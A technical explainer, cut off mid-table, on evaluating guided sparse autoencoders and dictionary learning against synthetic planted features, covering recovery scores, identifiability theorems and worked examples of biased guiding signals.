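# Testing guided dictionary learning on synthetic models with planted features

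## What a planted-feature test is and how recovery is scored

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into simpler parts. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer produces an activation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Many interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, think each activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful features, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is part of a date". Dictionary learning uses a large sample of activations to estimate a dictionary, which is a list of candidate features. Guided dictionary learning adds a signal that the researcher chooses, such as the order of the tokens or human labels.

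Nobody knows which features a language model has, or even how many, because training adjusts the weights to predict the next token without recording what any direction in the activations stands for. Researchers therefore judge a dictionary by indirect evidence: how accurately it rebuilds the activations, whether a simple classifier can find a familiar concept in it, and whether a second language model can describe in words when a given entry is active. The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on planted features, warns that the noise in such evidence makes it hard to tell a better method from one that is merely different. A dictionary can also score well without being fully trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with some of their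 weights frozen or held near random starting values scored 0.87 on the description test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries.

A planted-feature test checks a dictionary against known features, which a real model doesn't provide. The researcher invents the features, generates data from them, trains a dictionary on the data alone and then compares the dictionary with those features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat such a test as a lower bound on difficulty, because a method that fails on data built to suit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, since real activations may have structure that the researcher did not plant.

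### The generating equation

Most planted-feature data come from one equation:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b + ε

Here a is the activation. Each planted feature i has a unit-length direction dᵢ and a strength cᵢ, which is zero on most examples. The vector b is a constant offset and ε is random noise. Papers differ in which extra terms they include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include an offset but no noise, while Shi and colleagues allow a residual that can represent noise or structure outside the model.

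Most of the synthetic data's realism comes from how the feature strengths are generated. In SynthSAEBench, the generator first draws one random number per feature from a joint normal distribution, so that some features tend to fire together. A feature fires when its number exceeds a threshold, which the designers set to give that feature its chosen firing rate. The generator then draws a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. Finally, it can impose rules, such as that "golden retriever" may fire only when "dog" does. The experimenter keeps a record of every strength on every example.

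The feature directions usually outnumber the dimensions of the activation, which forces some of them to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Shi and colleagues' formal definition also requires that a single decoding procedure can recover the strength of every feature to within a stated tolerance.

Three features in two dimensions, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse, show what overlap does. Place the directions 120 degrees apart:

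d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Without the offset and noise, if only feature 1 fires, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). A simple method estimates each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the estimates are 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If feature 2 also fires, with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the estimates are 1.5, 0 and 0. The method misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. A slower procedure that searches for the combination with the fewest active features, allowing no negative strengths, would still find 2 and 1. But if all three features fire with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing fires, so no procedure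 can distinguish the two cases. How much a method recovers therefore depends on how often the planted features fire together, as well as on the method.

### The autoencoder and the three guiding signals

The standard tool for dictionary learning on language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent. An encoder computes the values z of the latents, and a decoder turns those values back into an activation â:

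z = σ(E(a − b′) + e)

â = Wz + b′

E and W are matrices of learned weights, and e and b′ are learned offsets. The function σ is usually some variant of a rule that sets negative numbers to zero, so most latents are silent on any one input. Column j of W is the decoder direction wⱼ, which latent j adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

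Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(z)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. S(z) penalizes latent activity, often through the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values for each input.

Neither part of this loss includes the true features. Researchers hope that the sparse description of the data with the lowest loss will use them, but whether it does depends on the data. An extra signal is meant to make this more likely, and three kinds recur in the literature.

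A temporal signal identifies which activations come from nearby positions in the same sequence, so that the training procedure can use this information. In a passage about chess, a "chess" feature might stay active for a hundred tokens, while a "comma" feature is active for only one. A loss term can reward chosen latents for changing little between neighbouring positions, which pushes them towards representing topics rather than punctuation.

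A label signal is a set of annotations that mark which concept is present. For example, someone tags each sentence as French or not French, and a term in the loss ties one latent to the tag.

A paired signal consists of two related inputs whose activations differ in only some concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The opening adjective, colour and texture change, but the shape and object stay the same. If concepts add linearly, subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two phrases share. Their autoencoder trains on these differences without labels for the concepts that changed, so the guidance comes from the choice of inputs and not from an extra term in the loss.

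All of these signals can mislead. The French sentences in a labelled set may also be the ones about Paris, and a pair meant to differ in gender may also differ in formality. A latent that follows the signal will then shift systematically away from the feature the researcher wanted. This shift is hard to detect in a language model because nobody knows the feature's true direction. When the feature is planted, the experimenter knows its direction and can measure the angle between it and the latent.

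### Two test beds

The equation above produces synthetic activations, which are vectors generated without a network. The experimenter fixes the whole representation, including every direction and overlap, so the comparison is exact. But the experimenter has also assumed an answer to the large question of what shape features take inside a trained network.

A toy network removes part of that assumption. The experimenter trains a small network on data with known variables, and training determines how the network represents them. In the simplest case, which Shi and colleagues trace to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues, the network is trained to compress a list of sparse feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The experimenter picks the values, but the directions in the narrow layer are learned weights, which anyone can inspect after training. Larger examples include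 transformers (the network type behind current language models) trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games, where the board state is known at every move.

If a feature is missing on synthetic activations, either the dictionary failed to find it or the data did not contain enough information to find it. With a trained network, it is also possible that the network never represented the variable. Shi and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which simple supervised classifiers had detection scores below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts. A test on a toy network therefore needs a supervised classifier as a reference. Such a test may also have no true direction to compare against, in which case only the firing of the latents can be scored.

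### Scoring recovery

A recovery score rests on two choices: whether to compare directions or firing, and how to pair latents with planted features.

The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest scoring method finds the latent closest to each planted feature and counts the feature as recovered if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8, a lenient cutoff that admits angles of up to 37 degrees. Conjecture, an AI research company that ran an early planted-feature test of sparse autoencoders in 2022, averaged the best cosines instead of counting. Under either rule, one latent can be the best match for several features.

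The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules that out by pairing latents and features one to one. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, define a version for known dictionaries, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopt it. With L latents and N planted features, it is

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. A standard routine, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the highest total. The divisor deserves a look. SynthSAEBench recommends 4,096 latents for data with 16,384 planted features, so the average covers 4,096 pairs, and the 12,288 features without a partner do not lower it.

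Other papers use the same name for a score based on activations. They compute the correlation between a latent's value and a planted feature's strength across many examples, then match and average as before.

The F1 score also depends on when a latent fires, but only on whether it is on or off. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the planted feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either one is low.

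Explained variance measures reconstruction and equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations. It can be computed without planted features, and it is a weak indicator of whether they were recovered. Conjecture found that an autoencoder with too weak a sparsity penalty could reconstruct its toy data well but recover the planted directions poorly.

The MCC can be high even when a latent blends two features. Suppose two planted features are at right angles, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Latent A points halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), and latent B points exactly along d₂. A has cosine 0.71 with either feature, while B has cosine 0 with feature 1 and cosine 1 with feature 2. Pairing A with feature 1 and B with feature 2 gives an average of (0.71 + 1) / 2 = 0.85. The opposite pairing gives 0.35, so the MCC is 0.85, which is fairly high for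 a dictionary with no clean latent for one of its two features. In a dictionary of ten latents, nine of them perfect, the same blend would give an MCC of 0.97.

For the firing scores, each latent's value is the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction. Latent A then fires whenever either feature does. If the features are independent, A fires on 19% of examples, and feature 1 is present in 10 out of every 19 of those. Precision for feature 1 is 0.53, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.69. The correlation between A's value and the strength of feature 1 is √((1 + ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between the two planted features. The table gives the whole dictionary's scores for independent features and for features with a correlation of 0.8.

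| Score | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features with a latent above cosine 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| MCC on decoder directions | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MCC on activations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mean F1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The latents are identical in both columns and only the data differ. The scores on firing rise because a latent that responds to both features makes fewer visible mistakes when the features usually occur together. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that MCC on activations approaches 1 as the correlation between the true factors approaches 1, even for an encoder that mixes all of them. The two versions can also disagree in the opposite way. A latent that fires exactly in step with feature 1, but whose decoder direction is halfway to feature 2, would score 1 on activations and 0.71 on directions.

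Results called MCC may therefore measure different things. In the sparse-shift paper, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues correlate the values of learned units with concept labels, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare decoder directions with planted ones. The sparse-shift paper's 0.90 for word pairs with correlated language changes is not on the same scale as the 0.79 that Decode Research lists for the best autoencoder at one sparsity setting. Each approach also has variants. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses a rank correlation, which stays the same under any steadily increasing distortion of the values, whereas the sparse-shift paper uses a linear correlation. It is better to report both decoder cosine and the correlation of coefficients, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does for the same matched latents, though it compares training runs with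 each other and not with planted features.

MCC on activations has two further weaknesses, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues demonstrated on encoders built by hand to rule out accidents of training. When an encoder kept one factor perfectly and dropped all the others, the score stayed at 1.0, for the same reason that the unpartnered features in SynthSAEBench go uncounted. An encoder that returned pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many units as there were examples, because among many random columns some always correlate with the factors by chance. They advise distrusting the score once the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. Their own analysis suggests that the inflation doesn't depend on this ratio alone, since the chance level grows roughly as √(2 log m / n) for m units and n examples. That is about 0.11 for 500 units and 1,000 examples, so the inflation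 is worst when the sample is very small. Scoring a random encoder on the same data takes little compute and measures the chance level directly.

### What a fair test of guidance needs

A guided autoencoder may reach an MCC of 0.9 on planted data simply because the data was easy. To test whether guidance helped, the experiment needs an unguided control with the same generator, number of latents, sparsity and amount of training, repeated over several random starts. Matching sparsity is important because a guiding term often changes how many latents fire, and that change can affect the scores regardless of what information the signal carries.

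The guided autoencoder should then receive a correct signal. With planted data, the experimenter can easily provide one by reading perfect labels off the recorded strengths or by generating pairs in which exactly one feature changes. If a method cannot beat its control under these conditions, it will not do so with human annotation.

The guided method should also be tested with a deliberately wrong signal, either shuffled or biased. Shuffling the labels, or the order of the tokens, destroys the information but leaves the extra term in the loss. Any gain that survives must come from the term itself, perhaps because it discourages redundant latents. A biased signal is closer to what happens in practice. For example, the labels for feature 1 might also mark a fifth of the appearances of feature 2, or a second feature might change along with the intended one in the pairs used for guidance. The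 experimenter can vary the size of the bias to measure how far the latent moves for a given error in the signal, which users with imperfect labels need to know.

Finally, the test needs a separate score for the planted features that the signal does not cover. A dictionary has a limited number of latents and a limit on their total activity, so improving recovery of the labelled features may worsen recovery of the rest. An average over all the features can hide this. For example, if 100 planted features are each matched at a cosine of 0.70, and labels for five of them raise those five to 1.00 while the other 95 slip to 0.68, the overall MCC moves from 0.700 to 0.696. A reader would conclude that the guidance did nothing. Separate averages would show a large gain on the five labelled features and a small loss on the other 95.

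## Theory: when an extra signal determines the features

A theorem can cover every dataset that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment on planted features can show only that guidance helped on the dataset tested. The relevant theorems concern identifiability. Features are identifiable if the data and the training objective leave only one solution, apart from differences in the order and scale of the latents. Scale can differ because a latent's values can double if its decoder direction halves in length. The best possible result is therefore recovery up to order and scale, which is why the MCC ignores both.

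### Why reconstruction alone is not enough

Let the planted directions be the columns of a matrix D, and leave out the offset and noise, so that each activation is a = Dc. For any invertible matrix L,

a = Dc = (DL)(L⁻¹c)

A dictionary with directions DL and strengths L⁻¹c rebuilds every activation perfectly, even though each direction may blend all the planted features. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activation is (3, 1), so the true strengths are 3 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce the same activation with strengths 2 and 1. If strengths may be negative, the blended and planted dictionaries both have zero error on every possible example, so more data will not distinguish them.

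Sparsity removes some of this freedom. When only the first planted feature fires, giving (3, 0), the planted dictionary needs one active unit and the blended one needs two. But if both features fire on every example, both dictionaries need two active units, so they are equally sparse.

The sparse-shift paper by Joshi and colleagues reviews theorems about when sparsity alone is enough to determine the features. Some cover dictionaries with more features than dimensions, but these typically require incoherence, meaning that no two planted directions lie close together, as well as limits on how the features fire. Joshi and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. That argument conflates two kinds of correlation. Incoherence is about the angles between directions, and two features can fire together constantly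 even if their directions are at right angles. With synthetic activations, an experimenter can vary these angles independently of how often the features fire together.

The classical theorems also describe a procedure that searches for the best sparse strengths separately for each activation. An SAE replaces this search with a single encoder pass. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by O'Neill and colleagues that the standard encoder cannot match the optimal search, even when the dictionary is recoverable. The same gap appeared in the example with three directions at 120 degrees, where dot products missed a feature that a search would have found.

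### Earlier work in independent component analysis

The idea of using an extra signal to determine the features comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed sources, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. ICA assumes that the sources vary independently. If the mixing is linear and at most one source follows a normal distribution, independence determines the sources up to order and scale. Two normal sources can't be separated from each other this way because independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

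Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough to identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear. Later work restored identifiability by adding information about time. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. If the sources' variability differs between segments, the network must extract information about the sources to do this, and its learned features match simple functions of the sources up to a linear mixture.

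Another line of work assumed that changes are sparse. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* modelled factors that usually change little between video frames but occasionally make large jumps. Locatello and colleagues (2020) used pairs of observations that share some unknown factors, and Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) used sparse influences from one time step to the next. The main result on sparse shifts uses a counting argument from a 2023 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues.

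### The sparse-shift autoencoder

The sparse-shift autoencoder trains on the differences between the activations of paired inputs. Let c and c̃ be the feature strengths for the two inputs, and let s = c̃ − c be the shift. The difference vector is

δ = ã − a = D(c̃ − c) = D_V s_V

V is the set of features that change in at least one pair in the dataset. D_V contains only the directions of those features, and s_V contains only their shifts. The constant offset and the unchanged features cancel. The theory assumes there is no noise, which would not cancel.

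The encoder and decoder are linear apart from learned offsets:

ŝ = E(δ − b′) + e

δ̂ = Wŝ + b′

Unlike a standard SAE, this encoder keeps negative values, since a feature can weaken as well as strengthen between the two inputs. Training minimises the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖² under a constraint:

average number of nonzero entries in ŝ ≤ β

So the autoencoder must explain the differences accurately while using few changes per pair. The number of changes has no useful gradient, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of their absolute values. They also normalise the decoder directions, because otherwise the network could meet the limit by shrinking ŝ and enlarging W, without making ŝ any sparser. The proofs concern the exact count, so they do not strictly cover the version that people train.

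### Without the sparsity limit: a linear mixture

Proposition 1 describes what reconstruction of the differences achieves when there is no sparsity constraint. Every optimal solution has

W = D_V L

for some invertible matrix L. Each decoder direction is then a blend of the directions in V, and the encoder recovers the shifts in the corresponding blended form. This is the same ambiguity as before, but now confined to the features that change.

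The result rests on three assumptions, apart from the absence of noise:

- Activations depend linearly on feature strengths. Without this, subtraction would not cancel the unchanged features.
- No direction in V is a weighted sum of the others. Two different shifts therefore never produce the same difference vector.
- The observed shifts span all |V| dimensions, where |V| is the number of features in V. If two features always changed by equal amounts, the data would contain only their sum, and no method could tell how much of the difference came from each.

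The proof starts with a zero-error solution that uses D_V as the decoder and its pseudo-inverse (a matrix that undoes D_V on the differences D_V can produce) as the encoder. Since zero error is possible, every optimal solution must also have zero error, so WED_V s_V = D_V s_V for every observed shift. Because the shifts span the whole space, WED_V = D_V. The matrix ED_V therefore loses no information. It is also square, because the autoencoder has exactly |V| latents, so it has an inverse, which is L.

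Extra supervision could remove L at this stage. If a researcher had, for each feature in V, some pairs known to differ only in that feature, they could solve for the mixture directly. Joshi and colleagues instead use sparsity, which does not require knowing what changed.

### With the sparsity limit: order and scale

Proposition 2 adds the constraint, with β equal to the true average number of changes per pair. Every optimal solution then has decoder directions that match the planted directions in V up to order and scale. Adding one of these directions to an activation changes only one feature, whereas adding a direction from Proposition 1 could change every feature.

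The stronger result needs more variety in the pairs. For any two features j and k in V, there must be some pairs in which j changes while k stays fixed. This can hold even when many features change at once. For example, it holds if every pair changes all the features but one, and each feature stays fixed in some pairs. Two features may also tend to change together, as long as each sometimes changes without the other.

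Take "dog" and "golden retriever" as an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose every pair replaces some dog with a cat, and in some of them the dog is a golden retriever. "Golden retriever" then never changes unless "dog" does. Now let the "dog" latent report s_dog + α·s_gold for any number α, instead of s_dog. Barring exact cancellation, this blend is nonzero on exactly the same pairs as before, so it costs nothing in sparsity. The reconstruction stays perfect if the decoder direction for "golden retriever" becomes

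d_gold − α·d_dog

The data cannot determine α, so the "golden retriever" direction can tilt towards or away from "dog" by any amount. Pairs that replace a golden retriever with a poodle would determine α, because they change "golden retriever" while keeping "dog" the same.

The remaining requirement is that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Suppose two features can only switch on or off, so every change is +1 or −1. Both change in 60% of pairs, in the same or opposite directions equally often, and exactly one changes in the other 40%. The true shifts use an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 nonzero entries per pair. The blend (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) needs one nonzero entry when both features change and two when only one does, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so choosing the sparser option would give the wrong answer. With continuous changes, exact cancellation of this kind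 has probability zero.

### Why mixing makes shifts less sparse

The proof of Proposition 2 works by counting how often each latent is active, meaning nonzero. A latent that tracks one feature is active only when that feature changes. A latent that blends several features is active whenever any of them changes, because the changes never cancel exactly. Blending can therefore only increase how often a latent is active.

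Take two features, and let each change alone in a third of pairs and both change in the remaining third. The average counts are:

| Latents | Average nonzero entries |
|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 4/3 |
| s₁ + s₂ and s₂ | 5/3 |
| s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ | 2 |

In the general case, because L is invertible, each latent can be matched to a different feature that it contains. Each latent is then active at least as often as its matched feature changes, so the total can equal the true total only if no latent is active while its matched feature stays fixed. For every other feature, there is some pair in which that feature changes and the matched feature does not. A latent that also contained the other feature would be active on that pair, so if the totals are equal, each latent contains only its matched feature.

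The same counting shows how much better the right answer scores than a wrong one. In the dog example, if "golden retriever" changes without "dog" in one pair out of a thousand, blending "golden retriever" into the "dog" latent raises the average count by only 0.001. The theorem assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, so a gap of any size is enough. In a real training run with an approximate penalty, such a small gap might have no effect.

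The limit β also needs to be about right. In the two-feature example, if β is at least 4/3 but below 5/3, the only solutions with zero error are unmixed. A higher limit allows mixtures, and a lower one makes perfect reconstruction impossible, so the theorem no longer applies. Nobody knows the true average on real data, so Joshi and colleagues chose the limit by looking for settings at which separate training runs agreed.

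### Superposition and dictionary size in the sparse-shift theorem

The theorem allows more features than dimensions in total, but the features that change cannot outnumber the dimensions, because no direction in V can be a weighted sum of the others. The directions in V may still overlap. Any two of the three directions at 120 degrees satisfy the theorem's requirement, but all three together do not. The difference vector is (1, 0) both when feature 1 rises by 1 and when features 2 and 3 each fall by 1, so a linear encoder must give the same output in both cases.

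This cap is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that researchers can build pairs by drawing any two texts from a dataset. V includes every feature that differs in at least one pair, so random pairing would bring in nearly every feature that varies across the dataset. The number of such features could far exceed the thousand or so dimensions that Joshi and colleagues cite as typical. Carefully chosen pairs keep V small, but the choice then determines which features the method can find, because the theorem gives no directions for features outside V.

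The guarantee covers decoder directions and changes between paired inputs, but not whether a feature is present in a single input. The proof determines the encoder's behaviour only on vectors that the directions in V can produce. A single activation also contains the features that stayed fixed within pairs, and the encoder may respond to those arbitrarily.

The propositions set the number of latents to |V|. Perfect reconstruction is impossible with fewer. With more, the counting argument still works for the exact constraint: |V| of the latents must carry independent information, which uses up the whole allowance β, so the spare ones must stay inactive. In practice, however, Joshi and colleagues report that MCC fell from 0.93–0.99 with the right number of latents to 0.69–0.76 with too many, and they could not tell whether greater mixing was the cause. If the counting argument is right, the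 drop must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the penalty used in place of the exact constraint, the choice of β, the limited data or the scoring.

### Token order: delayed and same-step influences

Token order carries information about how features influence one another. In a court ruling, for example, "appeals" near the start makes "affirmed" more likely later. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, write such influences into the model of the data and ask when they determine the features. For the token at position t, their model is

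a_t = Dc_t

c_t = Σ_τ B_τ c_{t−τ} + Mc_t + n_t

The matrix B_τ contains delayed influences. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on feature i after τ tokens. M contains influences within the same token, such as a feature for HTML tags raising a feature for HTML content. These same-token influences cannot form a loop. The vector n_t is noise, independent across features and tokens.

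Same-step influences introduce an ambiguity of their own. With a memory of one token, define new strengths c′_t = (I − M)c_t, where I is the identity matrix. The same activations then satisfy

a_t = D(I − M)⁻¹c′_t

c′_t = B(I − M)⁻¹c′_{t−1} + n_t

This description has different feature directions and no same-step influences, yet it fits the data equally well. Among such descriptions, the theorem selects the one with the fewest links between features. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, which has three features, the true description has six nonzero entries, four in B and two in M. Rewriting it as above gives seven, all in the new B, so the true description is sparser by only one entry.

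The theorem itself counts links in a graph that joins two features, at the same token or at nearby ones, if they remain dependent once all the other variables are known. It requires three conditions:

- Smoothness. The joint probability density of the feature strengths is smooth and positive everywhere.
- Sufficient variability. Different past values change the distribution of later strengths in enough independent ways. This plays the same role as the differences between segments in time-contrastive learning.
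- Sparse relations. No feature has a neighbour in the graph that is also linked to all of its other neighbours. If feature i had such a neighbour j, the latent for i could absorb some of j without adding a link.

Both the sparse-relations condition and the requirement on pairs in the sparse-shift theorem require two features to differ in their pattern of links or changes, respectively. Otherwise, blending the features would not make the pattern less sparse.

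Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the distribution of the activations with the fewest links recovers the features up to their order and a distortion of each feature's scale. Li and colleagues (2025) proved this for nonlinear mixing. Song and colleagues add that with a linear D and a linear encoder, the distortion can only be multiplication by a constant. If, in addition, no two linked features at the same token receive identical sets of delayed influences, the direction of every influence is also identifiable.

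The linear restriction also lets the method handle more dimensions. Song and colleagues report that the nonlinear method of Li and colleagues ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, while theirs trained at 1,024. Their autoencoder adds penalties to the reconstruction error for the absolute size of the estimated noise and of the entries of B and M. As with sparse shifts, the training procedure uses a substitute for the exact count of links in the theorem.

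### Gaps in the temporal theorem

The variability condition, as printed, seems impossible to satisfy in the one-token case for which Song and colleagues state their linear result. The condition uses derivatives that measure how the strengths at one token affect the joint distribution of the next three. Each past value gives a list of these derivatives, and the lists together must span every dimension. But with a memory of one token, the past affects the second and third tokens only through the first. The entries for the second token are therefore always zero, so the lists cannot span every dimension. A longer memory might avoid the problem, or the condition might need restating.

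The smoothness condition also excludes the Laplace noise used in the paper's synthetic tests, because its density has a sharp peak at zero. The method still reached an MCC of about 0.9, and linear ICA probably explains why. The part of each activation that the past does not predict equals D(I − M)⁻¹n_t, a linear mixture of independent, non-normal noise. ICA can identify that mixture up to order and scale. If there are no same-step influences, ICA gives D directly. Otherwise, separating D from (I − M)⁻¹ depends on the sparsity of B and M.

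The proof treats the map from features to activations as reversible. For a linear map, this requires having no more features than dimensions, which excludes superposition. In a footnote, Song and colleagues extend the result to larger dictionaries by citing work on sparse codes, where the strengths can still be recovered from the activation if few features are active at once. But the smoothness condition requires a positive density for every combination of strengths, and a feature that is exactly zero on most tokens has no such density. The theorem therefore rules out the sparse firing that the extension needs. In this theorem, the relations between features are sparse, but the features themselves are active on every token.

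The theorem also assumes a dictionary of the correct size. Song and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, using dictionaries of 768, 3,072 and 6,144 latents. They describe only the 768-latent dictionary as matching the theory, but their main examples come from the one with 3,072 latents.

### How many comparisons determine a dictionary

A person or a language model could also guide dictionary learning by judging similarity. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, studies how many such judgments are needed. An agent takes three lists of feature strengths, x, y and z, and reports whether the combination Dx is closer to Dy or to Dz. The learner then picks any answer consistent with the reports.

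Distances between combinations depend on D only through the matrix

Φ = DᵀD

whose entries are the dot products between feature directions. With p features, Φ is symmetric and has p(p + 1)/2 independent entries. Multiplying all of them by a positive number changes no comparison, so the learner needs to determine p(p + 1)/2 − 1 quantities. A report that two combinations y and z have equal length gives one linear equation, yᵀΦy = zᵀΦz. The counts in Kumar's theorems follow mostly from this arithmetic.

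| Who chooses the strengths | Strengths allowed | Comparisons sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Any | about r(r + 1)/2 + (p − r) − 1 |
| Agent | At most two nonzero | p(p + 1)/2 |
| Random sampling | Any | about p(p + 1)/2 |
| Random sampling | Mostly zero | on the order of p², times a factor that depends on the sampling |

Here r is the rank of Φ, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Superposition therefore makes the task easier when the agent can choose freely. The three directions at 120 degrees have p = 3 and r = 2, so three comparisons are enough instead of five. One of them shows that firing all three features equally is the same as firing none. If the agent can use at most two features at a time, it may lose this advantage, because describing a dense pattern then takes many separate comparisons.

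When sampled strengths are mostly zero, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It requires every pair of features to appear together in a usable sample, which can take many samples. In a test with ten features, 55 samples gave a close match at moderate sparsity. When each strength was zero 97% of the time, the estimate was still improving as Kumar raised the number of samples towards 1,100.

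Kumar also tried to recover the Φ of an existing SAE dictionary with 4,096 latents, trained on 512-dimensional activations of a chess-playing network. The score was the correlation between the entries of the true and learned matrices. It was 0.94 with freely chosen strengths and 134,912 comparisons, and 0.98 with two features at a time and about 8.4 million comparisons. With random strengths and three active features, it was 0.72 after one million comparisons and 0.97 after ten million.

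These counts assume very informative answers. Kumar's agent rescales one combination until the two distances are exactly equal and reports the result, which requires it to know Φ already. An ordinary answer, such as "closer to this one", gives only an inequality, and a finite number of inequalities cannot generally fix a continuous quantity exactly. A person could not say how much to strengthen "house" to make two scenes exactly equidistant, so the number of human judgments needed for a given accuracy remains an open question.

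The remaining ambiguity also goes beyond order and scale. Rotating every direction in D together leaves Φ unchanged, so Φ gives the angles between features but not their directions in the model's activations. Kumar proves that if the rows of D are at right angles, only rotations and sign changes remain undetermined. Otherwise, the learner also needs examples of actual activations with known strengths.

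Kumar's theorems allow more features than dimensions without any special condition. They don't address how to choose the dictionary size, because the agent and the learner already share a list of p features and express every comparison in terms of it. In a planted-feature test, that would mean telling the learner before training how many features exist and letting it refer to each one by number. An SAE has to work out both from the activations.

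## Worked calculations: how a misleading signal shifts a learned feature

The theorems give conditions under which guidance finds the planted features, but not the size of the error when a condition fails. Two planted features, A and B, are enough to calculate that error. A has direction (1, 0) and B has direction (0, 1). Each has strength 1 when it fires, and there is no offset or noise. Except where the text names a source, the numbers below are illustrative calculations for this setup, not published findings.

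### Accurate labels for a correlated feature

Suppose A means "French" and B means "about Paris". B occurs in 60% of the examples that contain A and in 10% of the rest. A researcher labels A without a single mistake. The simplest way to turn the labels into a direction is to subtract one average activation from the other:

mean with A = (1, 0.6)

mean without A = (0, 0.1)

difference = (1, 0.5) = A + 0.5B

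The cosine between this difference and A is 1/√(1² + 0.5²) = 0.894, an angle of about 27 degrees. The tilt comes entirely from B being 50 percentage points more common when A is present, so more data or more careful labelling would not reduce it.

An autoencoder can end up with the same direction. Suppose one latent equals 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and no other latent responds to B. On examples without A, the reconstruction is just the decoder offset b′, and the offset with the lowest squared error is the mean of those examples, (0, 0.1). On examples with A, the reconstruction is b′ plus the latent's decoder direction w, and the best reconstruction is again the mean, (1, 0.6). Therefore w = (1, 0.5), so the latent adds half a unit of "Paris" every time it fires, even though it fires on exactly the right examples.

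If B has its own latent, the error can fall to zero with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). No other directions achieve this, because some examples contain only A, some only B and some neither. The labelled latent's direction therefore returns to A, although its label has not changed.

A latent that detects B only some of the time removes part of the tilt. Let A be present in 20% of examples, which makes B present in 20% as well, and let B's latent miss some appearances at random:

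| Share of B's appearances detected | Best direction for A's latent | Cosine to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A + 0.50B | 0.894 |
| 50% | A + 0.31B | 0.954 |
| 90% | A + 0.08B | 0.997 |
| 100% | A | 1.000 |

The quality of a labelled latent therefore depends on latents that have no labels. But the label helps even in the worst row, because a single unguided latent with no sparsity penalty would reconstruct these data best by pointing halfway between A and B, at a cosine of 0.707 to each.

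### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe this kind of mixing in unguided autoencoders. When there are fewer latents than features and the features are correlated, reconstructing two features imperfectly can give a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. They trained autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, with f₁ present in 25% of examples. The calculation above predicts a shift equal to the difference between the two conditional rates of f₂:

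| Relation between features | Rate of f₂ with f₁ | Rate of f₂ without f₁ | Predicted shift | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Latent matches f₁ |
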